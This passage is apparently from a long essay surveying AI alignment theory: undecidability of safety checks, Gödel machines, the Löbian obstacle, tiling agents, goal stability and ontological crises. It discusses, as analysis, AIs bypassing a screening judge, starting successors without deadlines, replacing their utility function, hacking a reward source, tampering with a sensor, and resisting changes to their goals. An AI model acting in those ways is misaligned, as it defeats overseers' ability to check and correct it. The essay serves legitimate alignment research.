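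They also suggest giving an AI an incentive to stop, by subtracting a penalty that grows with time from its reward. If the largest possible reward is 100 and the penalty after *t* hours is *e*^(0.1*t*), the penalty exceeds any reward after about 46 hours, so the AI does best to finish before then. Unlike a counter that ends the program, this works only if the AI pursues the reward its designers specified, and no general method can verify that it does.

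Both versions limit what the system can do, and *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges this for the time penalty. An AI that has to finish within two days can't spend a year on a research problem unless someone keeps restarting it, which brings back the loop. Melo and colleagues also stress that stopping doesn't make an AI safe. It makes safety decidable in principle, but the AI could still do harm before the deadline, or use its last step to start a successor that has no deadline.

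### What self-modification adds

A proof about one program doesn't automatically cover the programs it turns into. Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule that converts each program into its next version. For a broad class of such rules, Rice's theorem implies that no general method can tell which programs will keep their current status, safe or unsafe, after the next change. Gumbau Mezquita infers that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

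This inference is mistaken, as a toy example shows. Suppose that each new version adds 1 to every answer that the previous version would have given. Call a program safe if it always gives an answer and never answers 100. Now consider two programs:

- The first takes a number *y* and runs some other program *T* for *y* steps. It answers 99 if *T* has stopped by then, and 0 if it hasn't. This program is safe now, but its next version will answer 100 for some *y* if and only if *T* ever stops.
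- The second answers 200 to everything. Its next version answers 201, the one after that 202, and so on.

The first program shows that, even among programs we know are safe now, no general method can identify those that will stay safe. But the second program never stops changing and will obviously always be safe. An overseer can therefore certify a changing system permanently if its changes stay within a class she has proved safe. Otherwise, she has to check every new version before it runs.

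The judge that screens outputs is one way to confine the changes. The rest of the system can change freely, and the guarantee holds as long as no version can alter or bypass the judge. A self-improving AI with access to all its own code could do either unless its designers prevented it. Another approach is to require a proof of safety with each change, though an AI that relies on its own proofs runs into the difficulty that Löb's theorem describes. Both approaches rule out improvements that nobody can verify, and a rival developer who allowed them might move faster.

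Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI itself, which would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This is a good objection to supervisors that must foresee everything a system might do. But a program that checks a finished proof, or blocks a fixed list of actions, can be much simpler than the system it supervises.

### Finite machines

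Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem does not arise for them. A computer with *M* bits of memory has 2^*M* possible states. If it receives no new input and uses no randomness, then within 2^*M* steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it will repeat itself forever. An observer could find out whether it stops by simulating it and counting the steps, which takes only about twice as much memory.

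The obstacle is the time it would take to check every state. A megabit of memory, far less than a phone has, allows 2^1,000,000 states, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Melo and colleagues suggest that designers aim for something more like 2⁸⁰, but checking even that many would take about 38,000 years at a trillion states a second. Chess is also finite, with roughly 10⁴⁴ positions, and nobody has worked out perfect play.

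Gumbau Mezquita adds that a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 is an obstacle to a guarantee for finite machines of every size. The theorem shows that no procedure can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. An overseer could avoid this obstacle by setting a maximum size, but she would still have too many states to examine one by one. She would need arguments that cover many states at once, like the one about the program that counts up from 200.

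### Irreducible but partly predictable

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its later states much more quickly than running it step by step. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will be irreducible, and therefore unpredictable. The claim is plausible for exact behaviour, but coarser predictions may still be possible.

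Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and at every step its new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that irreducible processes can become predictable if one groups the cells into blocks and keeps only some of the information about each block. This is true of at least one automaton that can run any program.

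Rule 146 shows how coarse-graining works. A cell becomes 1 if it and both neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. The resulting patterns look irregular. Suppose we divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block full if all its cells are 1. A block will be full three steps later if and only if it and both neighbouring blocks are full now. We can therefore predict, without simulating the surrounding cells, that an isolated stretch of 30 full blocks will lose a block at each end every three steps and disappear after 45 steps.

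Rule 110 is a cellular automaton that can run any program, given the right starting row. No general method can answer every question about what it will eventually do. Yet we can prove that the pattern 01010 never appears after the starting row. Any five neighbouring cells depend on seven cells in the row before, and none of the 128 possible arrangements of those seven cells produces this pattern.

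A machine's ability to simulate any program does not by itself make harm unpredictable. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues also requires the machine to commit a harmful act once an arbitrary computation finishes. If the harmful act were something the machine's own rules never produce, as rule 110 never produces 01010, it wouldn't matter which programs the machine ran.

A coarse description helps an overseer only if it preserves the distinction she cares about. For example, the coarse description of rule 146 stops changing after the last full block disappears, but the individual cells may keep changing. Nobody has a general way to find a description of an AI that separates its harmful futures from its harmless ones and is simple enough to compute.

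### What an impossibility proof would have to show

The theorems rule out an automatic checker that correctly classifies every AI system as safe or dangerous. They also imply that any such checker that always answers and never approves a dangerous system must reject some safe ones. They don't rule out verifying a particular self-improving AI, or keeping it within limits without predicting what it will do.

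That may still be true for practical reasons. Nobody can prove much about what a trained network with billions of weights will do in the world. A proof would also depend on reliable hardware and a correct definition of harm. Yampolskiy quotes the further argument that, even with a proof, somebody could take the verified program, remove its safety features and distribute the result.

He also quotes Yudkowsky on what a real proof of impossibility would need to show. One version is that an AI can't modify itself many times while knowably keeping its aims stable and its total probability of failure low. None of these theorems comes close to proving this. If each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, failure becomes more likely than not after 693 changes. But if the chance starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves with every change, the total never exceeds 1 in 500. Keeping the total low therefore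 requires checks that become more reliable even as the system becomes more complicated.

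## Can a mind prove that its improved successor will be safe?

A self-improving mind could keep its total risk low if it checked each change with near certainty, and mathematical proof is the closest method to certainty. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making (*Gödel Machines*, 2003). He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose theorems also limit what it can do.

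### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs that share its time. One is an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may be quite bad at it. The other searches for a new program together with a proof of a "target theorem", which is that switching to the new program now has higher expected utility than continuing with the old one. Utility is whatever measure of success the designers wrote down. Once the search succeeds, the machine runs the new program, which may overwrite almost everything.

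If the machine kept its current code, it would continue searching and might find a better rewrite later. The target theorem compares the rewrite with this option, so a proof of it shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, provided that the machine's axioms are consistent.

The machine can change almost anything about itself. It can change how it divides its time, replace its problem solver, speed up its proof search or add to its axioms. It can spend 10 years of a 100-year life building faster hardware. It can even replace its measure of success if it proves that the new measure is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber also mentions "uninteresting environments" in which repeating one pleasurable action forever brings the most reward. There the machine might delete its proof searcher and become stupid.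 So the proofs guarantee progress towards the goal as the designers wrote it, but that progress may not be safe.

Such proofs are seldom available. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass over any real improvement whose benefit can't be proved from its axioms. It also needs axioms about its hardware, its rewards and its environment's behavior, which people can rarely supply for real-world tasks. Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. Schmidhuber's initial search tries out short programs that write proofs, and gives each one a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with its length. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one step in every 10²⁰. If it needed 1,000 steps to write its proof, a computer that took a trillion steps a second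 could need more than 3,000 years to finish the proof.

Some cases are much easier. The machine only has to prove which of the two expected utilities is higher, not calculate them, and it may be simple to prove that doubling the speed of a much-used subroutine is worth the brief time the change takes. Schmidhuber seems wrong to add that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". People often adopt improvements because they worked in tests, and a later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, replaces proof with testing for this reason.

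Schmidhuber also considers what would prevent later changes from being destructive. He answers that the machine makes its first change only if it can prove that the change is useful, taking into account all the later changes it leads to. The machine therefore has to prove something about the judgement of a successor whose decisions it hasn't seen.

### Approving a design without knowing its actions

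According to Vinge's principle, a mind can't foresee everything a smarter successor will do, so it has to approve the successor based on its design. As Yudkowsky notes in *Vingean reflection*, Deep Blue's programmers were in the same position and relied on what they knew about how it searched through possible games.

Vingean reflection is an agent's reasoning about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent than it is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made it part of its research programme. MIRI's *New report* gives the aim as making this reasoning reliable. The usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, is little help because it assumes that the agent can work out what it would do in every future situation. MIRI's researchers turned to agents that rely on formal proofs. They didn't expect real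 AI systems to base all their behaviour on proofs, but they considered this the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe a simple agent of this type in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. The agent has a default action that people already consider acceptable, such as doing nothing. It also has a "suggester", which may be very clever but which nobody needs to trust. The suggester can propose any other action, but must attach a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof, then follows the suggestion if the proof is valid and takes the default if it isn't.

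An outsider can easily see that this agent never does worse than its default, as long as everything the agent can prove is true. The agent either takes the default or has a proof that its alternative is at least as good. The outsider doesn't need to know what the suggester will come up with. But the agent can't use the same argument to approve a successor built in the same way.

### The Löbian obstacle

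Let *T* be the formal theory in which the agent writes its proofs. It could be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive almost all of ordinary mathematics. "*T* proves *φ*" means that there is a proof of the statement *φ* from the axioms of *T*. To keep things simple, call an action safe if it is at least as good as the default. The difficulty then arises as follows:

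1. The parent acts only on proofs in *T*. Before it builds the successor, it has to prove in *T* that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. The successor follows the same rule. It departs from its default only if it has a proof in *T* that the alternative is safe.
3. The parent can read the successor's code. So it can prove in *T* that if the successor takes some action *a* other than the default, then *T* proves that *a* is safe.
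4. What it needs to prove is that if the successor takes *a*, then *a* is safe.
5. To get from line 3 to line 4, it needs a further premise for every action *a* that the successor might take: if *T* proves that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe.
6. According to Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, *T* can prove "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ*" only when *T* already proves *φ*.
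7. So *T* can supply the premise in line 5 for every action only if it already proves that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. If *T* proves only true things, it doesn't do this, and the parent can't approve the successor.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The parent can't prove by this route that its successor is safe, even if the successor is in fact safe, and even if it is an exact copy of the parent.

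Löb's theorem is surprising, because "if *T* proves it, then it's true" sounds like something that any sensible theory should accept about itself. The proof uses a sentence that refers to its own provability:

1. Suppose that *T* proves "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ*".
2. Let *L* be the sentence "if *T* proves *L*, then *φ*". Gödel showed how to construct sentences like this in arithmetic.
3. If *T* proves *L*, then *T* also proves that it proves *L*, because a proof is something that anyone can check step by step. From these two results *T* can derive *φ*.
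4. *T* is strong enough to follow the reasoning in line 3. So *T* proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *φ*".
5. Combining this with line 1, *T* proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *φ*". But this sentence is *L*, so *T* has now proved *L*.
6. By line 3, *T* proves *φ*.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where *φ* is "0 = 1". Then "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ*" means that *T* never proves a contradiction, and no consistent theory of this strength can prove this about itself.

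The obstacle applies to the mind but not necessarily to an overseer. An overseer who believes that *T* is reliable can use that belief, which *T* itself can't prove, to approve the successor. The parent has only *T* to work with, and *T* can't prove that an equally strong system is reliable.

Gödel machines have this problem and another one. To prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on unmodified, the machine has to show that carrying on wouldn't turn out even better. It can't show this because it can't prove that its own theory is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so the machine can't exclude the possibility that its unmodified self will find a faulty proof that happens to recommend the best possible program. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that this prevents the machine from proving that any change is better than carrying on. Their own agent avoids this difficulty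 because its default is a plain action rather than more searching.

### What goes wrong with too much trust

Adding the missing premise to *T* as an axiom, so that the agent assumes that whatever it proves is true, would not remove the obstacle. The resulting theory contains line 1 of Löb's argument for every statement, so it proves every statement, and the agent could prove that any action is safe.

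Fallenstein and Soares use a small example to show that the problem isn't just a technicality of formal logic. An agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each moment it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same position at the next moment. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will get pressed, so it's fine to do nothing now. Because the agent reasons this way at every moment, the button never gets pressed.

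In the procrastination paradox, an agent keeps putting off pressing a button because it trusts its later self to press it. Each delay looks reasonable, but the later self's only grounds for confidence are its trust in a still later self. An agent that reasons in ordinary ZFC avoids this mistake. It can't prove that waiting is as good as pressing, so it takes its default action, which is to press the button. The Löbian obstacle, which keeps the agent from trusting its successor, is useful here, and anyone who removes it has to make sure that the paradox doesn't return.

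### Successors with weaker theories

A theory can prove that a weaker theory's theorems are all true, but it can't prove this about its own. The simplest repair, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss, starts with *T*₀ = ZFC. *T*₁ adds to *T*₀ the axiom that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, *T*₂ adds the same axiom about *T*₁, and so on. (Strictly, there is one such axiom for each kind of statement.) These theories are all consistent if ZFC remains consistent when one adds an axiom that a certain very large infinite set exists, an assumption that many set theorists accept.

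A parent that reasons in *T*₇ can now approve a successor that reasons in *T*₆, because *T*₇ includes the missing premise as an axiom. That successor can approve one that reasons in *T*₅. After seven rewrites the agent reasons in *T*₀, which has no such axiom, so it can't approve another successor.

Starting with more levels only delays the point at which the agent runs out. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving the code unchanged also counts as choosing a successor, so the agent has to justify that choice too. If it began with a million levels and used one every second, it would run out in less than 12 days. It's also odd for an intelligence to improve itself by adopting a weaker logic each time, even if the difference would rarely affect a practical decision.

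Still, the repair works for a fixed number of changes. One reviewer in the *consolidated public reviews* of MIRI's research, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes an implementation in HOL, a logic used by proof-checking software. In it, a system that has to survive *n* rounds of checking approves a version that can survive *n* − 1. The reviewer points out that Gödel's theorems allow a system to check proofs in a logic that differs only slightly from its own.

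In 2013, Fallenstein found an endless sequence of theories, all of which prove only true statements, in which each theory proves that the next is reliable about statements of a certain form. These statements say that "at every time *t*, such-and-such holds", where a computer could check the claim for any particular *t*. "The AI has not destroyed the world by time *t*" is an example of such a claim, if the environment is computable. Because the sequence has no last member, an agent can go on approving successors indefinitely.

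This restriction also deals with the procrastination paradox. "Someone will eventually press the button" doesn't have the permitted form, because no check at any particular time could show that it is false. So the agent can't accept that statement just because its successor asserts it.

Many goals concern a total rather than a limit that must hold at all times. Fallenstein and Soares handle them by giving later rewards less and less weight, so that the total stays finite. A plan then does at least as well as the default exactly when, for every pair of cut-off times, the plan's rewards up to the first time plus the most it could earn afterwards are at least the default's rewards up to the second. A computer can check this for any given pair if the rewards are computable.

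This is probably the best result for agents that rely purely on proof, but the agent needs a complete formal description of its environment, and its goals must either use such discounting or fit the permitted form. Fallenstein and Soares call these solutions partial. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a report on a MIRI workshop, says that existing solutions dealt with both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox but were "by no means satisfactory". With both test problems solved, it had become harder to say exactly what was still missing.

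### Agents that reason with probabilities

A mind that acts on probabilities only needs to expect that its successor will choose at least as well as the mind itself could by forcing a choice now. It doesn't need to prove that its successor's proofs are true. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he didn't show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport try to show this in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

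In this research, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is never motivated to change them, so that they repeat over time as tiles repeat across a floor. The definition of trust can also apply to a person who trusts an AI, or to an AI that is content to let people correct it.

Some ways of making decisions fail this test. Suppose someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $10. If it lands tails, they give you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once you have seen heads, paying just loses you $10. An agent that decides based on what it has just learned will refuse to pay, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

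Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. It pays the $10 and has no reason to rewrite itself first.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the outset, with an action for every possible observation. Suppose the world is fair, meaning that an agent's success depends on what it does and not on how it came to do it. Then any policy that includes rewriting itself is worth exactly as much as a policy with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this short proof unsatisfying. An agent that settles all its future actions in advance leaves no decisions to entrust to its successor, and no real mind could plan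 so much at once.

In the more realistic version, the agent chooses each action when the time comes. This can go wrong if the agent can't coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red on the other occasion, it will press red. Pressing green twice would have paid more, so such an agent has a good reason to modify itself.

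The strongest theorem in *Understanding Trust* shows that the agent won't want to rewrite itself if five assumptions hold:

- Each rewrite changes the agent's response to just one observation, and can't force it to make further rewrites.
- Forcing a later action by a rewrite is worth the same as behaving identically now and taking that later action anyway.
- The agent expects its later choice, whatever it turns out to be, to do at least as well as the choice that belongs to the best possible combination of actions.
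- It is certain that the best later action considered by itself is also the one that belongs to that combination.
- It is certain that it always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Now suppose that the agent considers a rewrite that would force it to take action *b* tomorrow. The argument runs as follows:

1. By the second assumption, the rewrite is worth the same as pretending to make it today and doing *b* tomorrow anyway.
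2. This is one possible pair of actions for today and tomorrow, so it is worth no more than the best pair.
3. By the third and fourth assumptions, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action today, followed tomorrow by whatever then has the highest expected utility.
4. By the fifth assumption, the agent already expects to choose that way tomorrow. So the rewrite is worth no more than the best ordinary action today.

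The theorem is consistent with Vinge's principle because the agent never has to know what it will do tomorrow. But it relies on a very strong assumption about the agent's later choice, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also call the limit on rewrites severe. They expect to relax it but not remove it entirely, because some consequences of a permanent change are always still to come, so an agent can't learn from experience whether the change was a good idea.

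The last assumption looks just as unrealistic for current AI systems, which can hardly be certain about how they reach decisions. The theorem is also limited to an agent that already finds the best action by its own standards, and so has nothing to gain by thinking faster or more carefully. It explains why such an agent would not modify itself, but not how a limited mind could approve a successor that reasons better than it does.

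To cover that case, a theory has to allow for agents that are unsure about the results of calculations they haven't done. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements so that no simple betting strategy can exploit them. Its early probabilities can be almost anything, because the agent has had no time to think. An updateless agent would then be committing itself to the judgements it made when it knew least. Demski and colleagues list extra conditions that might prevent this and conjecture that a tiling theorem would follow, but they haven't proved one.

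Probabilistic reasoning doesn't remove every problem of this kind. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others designed a probabilistic system to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox affects it in almost the same form. Tiling preserves bad properties as readily as good ones, so an agent with a harmful goal that trusts its successors will pass the goal on to them.

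### Changes that carry their own proofs

Formal proofs have become much easier to produce since MIRI's early work, because language models can now write them and small programs can check them. The computer scientist Nada Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that a program should be free to modify itself as long as each change comes with a proof that the change preserves some stated property. The person, language model or search procedure that proposes a change doesn't need to be trustworthy, because a small checker, which Amin calls a gate, rejects any change whose proof fails.

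Her main example is a tower of interpreters. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, and each interpreter in the tower runs the one below it. A program at the bottom can request a change to the rules by which it runs. The gate requires a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that everything that worked before will still give the same result. It accepts a rule under which a number written in front of other numbers multiplies them, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a rule that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. A program can also change a gate's requirements, but only by passing the gate one level up.

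The proofs in this example are feasible because they concern a narrow property that Amin can state exactly. The gate only has to establish that old programs will still work, not that everything a cleverer successor proves will be true. The Lean checker also stays outside the system it protects, so the system never has to certify the logic used to approve it. Amin's open questions include the theory of repeated reflection and which systems no gate could govern.

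Applying this to a self-improving AI would be much harder. "The AI will not harm anyone" is not as easy to write in a formal language as "old programs give the same results", and most useful improvements to an AI are meant to change its results. Proofs of this kind seem best suited to particular parts of a system, such as the code that limits what an agent can access.

### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

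People change themselves and trust their later selves without proof. A student who decides to study medicine can't prove that she will have good judgement as a doctor, but she has ordinary evidence about herself and other doctors. Critics of MIRI's programme have argued that an AI could trust its successors in the same way, and that Löb's theorem is a problem only for agents that insist on proof. A respondent in an Open Philanthropy assessment shares this scepticism, but adds that anyone who considers the case "open-and-shut" has probably not engaged seriously with the other side.

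Another suggestion is never to modify the top level of the program. A fixed checker at that level would accept changes to everything beneath it, but only with a proof that each new version stays within certain limits. This avoids the obstacle if people can judge safety one version at a time. The designers trust the checker's theory *T* from outside, and each version is safe because it passed the check, so nobody needs a proof inside *T* that *T* is reliable.

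The obstacle returns if the mind wants to replace the checker with a better one, or to build a separate successor with its own checker. It also returns if a proof about one change has to cover all later changes, as in a Gödel machine. Defenders of MIRI's work add that MIRI's research started from the requirement of a proof for each change. They say the concern was that an agent of this kind can't even justify keeping itself as it is, not that some safe changes have no proof, which a cautious designer could accept.

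Fallenstein and Soares think formal logic suits reasoning about source code, though they grant that it is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They expect self-improving AIs to use it when they need very high confidence in what a successor's code will do. Such confidence matters mainly because small error rates compound over many changes. If each change has a 99.9% chance of being safe, and the changes are independent, the chance that 1,000 changes are all safe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

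| Reliability of each change | No failure in 100 changes | In 1,000 | In 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |

Ordinary testing can't easily establish a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Even a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce no failures in 1,000 trials 37% of the time. A mind that understood this could decide to make fewer changes, and a few large improvements might advance it more than a million small ones.

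The 37% figure also depends on two assumptions that may be too pessimistic. The first is that every failure is permanent. If an overseer detected and reversed 99% of failures, the chance of getting through 1,000 changes without an uncorrected failure would rise to 99%, but she would have to act before a flawed version could interfere with her checks. The second is that failures are independent. They might instead share a cause, such as a flaw that is present in every version and that the tests miss. If the chance of such a flaw were 0.1%, the chance that all 1,000 changes are safe would be 99.9%, but in the remaining case all of them would be unsafe and no test would reveal it.

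Errors in proofs can also share a cause. Schmidhuber notes that physical hardware produces errors, and suggests that a realistic Gödel machine should treat its theorems as true only with some probability. A false axiom about the environment would be worse than an occasional hardware fault, because every successor that inherited it could produce valid proofs that a dangerous change was safe.

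## Would a self-improving agent keep its goals?

An agent that can rewrite its whole program can also rewrite its goals, so it could swap a difficult goal for one it has already achieved. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent agent would not do this, and Bostrom made much the same argument in 2012. They expect such an agent to protect its goals even while it changes almost everything else about itself. The persistence of an agent's goals through its own changes is called goal stability.

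### The argument for goal stability

Imagine an AI that wants only to preserve a forest. Someone offers it a rewrite after which it will want only to build houses. The rewritten AI would probably achieve its new goal, but the AI that has to decide doesn't want houses. It predicts that its successor would cut down the trees, so it refuses. In general terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent predicts what each of its options would lead to, and judges the results by the goals it has now.
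2. Changing its goals, or building a successor with different goals, is one of these options.
3. A successor will pursue its own goals, not its predecessor's.
4. So a successor with different goals will usually achieve less of what the agent wants now.
5. So the agent will usually reject the change, and will try to stop anyone else from making it.

Keeping its goals is therefore useful to the agent whether it wants forests, houses or paper clips. This makes it a convergent instrumental goal, an intermediate aim that helps with almost any final goal. Bostrom's list of such goals also includes staying in existence, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. These aims can conflict, because becoming more intelligent may put the agent's goals at risk.

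Line 1 makes the strongest assumption. A man who takes lessons to learn to enjoy opera seems to be a counterexample, since he values evenings that only his future tastes will make enjoyable. One could reply that he always wanted to enjoy himself, and that opera is a means to this. But an AI whose goal was satisfaction in this sense could achieve it very quickly by changing what satisfies it.

### Three ways to value the future

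In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument and proved that it holds for only one of three agent designs. At each step in their model, the agent acts on the world and chooses the policy, or rule for picking actions, that it will follow at the next step. It can replace its policy directly or by replacing its utility function, which scores each step from 0 to 1. Ordinary learning doesn't count as a replacement, because a single policy can prescribe different actions after different experiences.

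The value of an action has the form

E[*u* + *γV*(*π*)]

Here *u* is the score for the coming step, *V*(*π*) is the value of all later steps if policy *π* chooses the actions, and *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Three kinds of agent fill in this formula differently:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step with the utility function that it will have by then.
- An **ignorant** agent uses its present utility function, and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it does to itself.
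- A **realistic** agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that its modified self will choose the actions.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that plays chess through a text interface. A bug allows it to send a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1", which gives everything the highest score. To add some numbers, suppose that the AI has 100 games left, and that it wins 60% of them if it tries and 5% if it doesn't care which moves it makes. Leaving out *γ* for simplicity, each agent expects these totals:

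| Agent | If it leaves itself alone | If it sends the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | 60 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent sends the command. It then has no reason to play well, and it may care only about surviving and preventing anyone from changing it back. Everitt and colleagues think that agents built to maximise their score at each step, as is common in reinforcement learning (training by reward), have this kind of incentive. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it might send the command by accident. The realistic agent refuses because it foresees that it would start losing, which is bad by its current standard.

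The theorem says that every policy a realistic agent adopts will do as well as its original one, by its original utility function, in every situation that the agent actually reaches. It requires three conditions:

- The agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, and knows how each change to itself would affect its later actions.
- Its utility function scores events in the world, and neither rewards nor punishes the changes themselves.
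- The world responds to what the agent does after a change, but not to the change itself.

The proof starts with an agent that has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act worse after some observation. Every observation in the model has some chance of occurring, so this successor is worth less on average than one that keeps the present policy. An optimal agent therefore won't choose it, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

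*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had earlier proved a similar result. Everitt and colleagues note that it shows only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, whereas their theorem covers every optimal policy. They also admit that the claim that the realistic agent performs well is nearly true by definition. The practical lesson is that designers need not penalize self-modification. Doing so could also prevent harmless changes, such as making the code faster.

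However, the theorem applies only to the utility function, not to the information that goes into it. The chess AI's utility function repeats the reward that the chess program sends. A realistic agent would refuse to send the command, but it might still hack the chess program so that it reports a win after every move. The designers would then not get what they wanted, even though the agent's goal had stayed the same.

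### Small errors of choice

No real agent always takes the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent that is nearly optimal, in the sense that its choices cost it at most a small amount *ε* of expected value as seen from the first step. They prove that the loss at step *t* can be as large as about

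min(*ε*/*γ*^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − *γ*))

The second term is the most that the agent could ever lose, which is 10 if *γ* is 0.9. Suppose that *ε* is 0.01, a thousandth of this maximum, and that some rewrite would make the agent useless from the 67th step onwards. At that step, the agent loses the full 10. Discounted to the first step, however, the loss is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, just under 0.01, so a nearly optimal agent may accept the rewrite. Halving *ε* delays the point of total loss by only about seven steps, because the possible loss grows exponentially over time.

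Errors of knowledge are less dangerous in this model. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 0.2, no matter how long it has been modifying itself. If its probabilities for each observation are wrong by up to one percentage point, it loses at most about 1.65. Such an agent always picks a successor that is at least as good by its own slightly mistaken standards, so its mistakes don't build up.

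These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it. The exponential growth also comes from judging later losses from the first step. If each new version had to be nearly optimal as judged from the moment it took over, then by definition it could lose at most 0.01 from that point on. An overseer with good enough tests could therefore stop the decline by testing each version afresh instead of relying on its predecessor's approval. Current systems need such tests, because Pu and colleagues report that even benign fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, can weaken a model's safety.

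### Goals that lose their meaning

An agent can reject successors with different goals only if it can tell which goals are different, and this becomes difficult when its model of the world changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an AI that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. The AI then learns quantum mechanics, and its new model may not include atoms at all. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its model of the world and its old goal has no clear meaning in the new one.

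De Blanc tried out a solution on a tiny example. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells, and it wants to stand in the cell at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program looks for a translation between the two models that lets each imitate the other as closely as possible, both in how the agent moves and in what it sees. The best translation it found was this:

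| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent's goal becomes standing in cell 5, which is still the right end. This seems correct, but other goals translate less neatly. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the old cell 3, which was both third from the left and second from the right. The translation gives a value of 1 to the new cell 4, which is second from the right, and about one half to the new cell 3, which is third from the left. If the designers had chosen the old cell because it was third from the left, the agent would now prefer the wrong one. Its old goal didn't distinguish the two descriptions because both referred to the same cell in the old model.

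De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. The method's answer also depends on a search that found several different solutions from random starting points. The agent could avoid the crisis if its goal were about its own senses, which don't change when its theories do. But designers care about a room's temperature, not the thermometer reading, and an agent whose goal is only the reading might tamper with the thermometer.

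Self-improvement makes such crises likely, because a smarter successor will probably understand the world in different terms. Copying the goal's text exactly would not prevent these crises.

### Changing goals to please or persuade others

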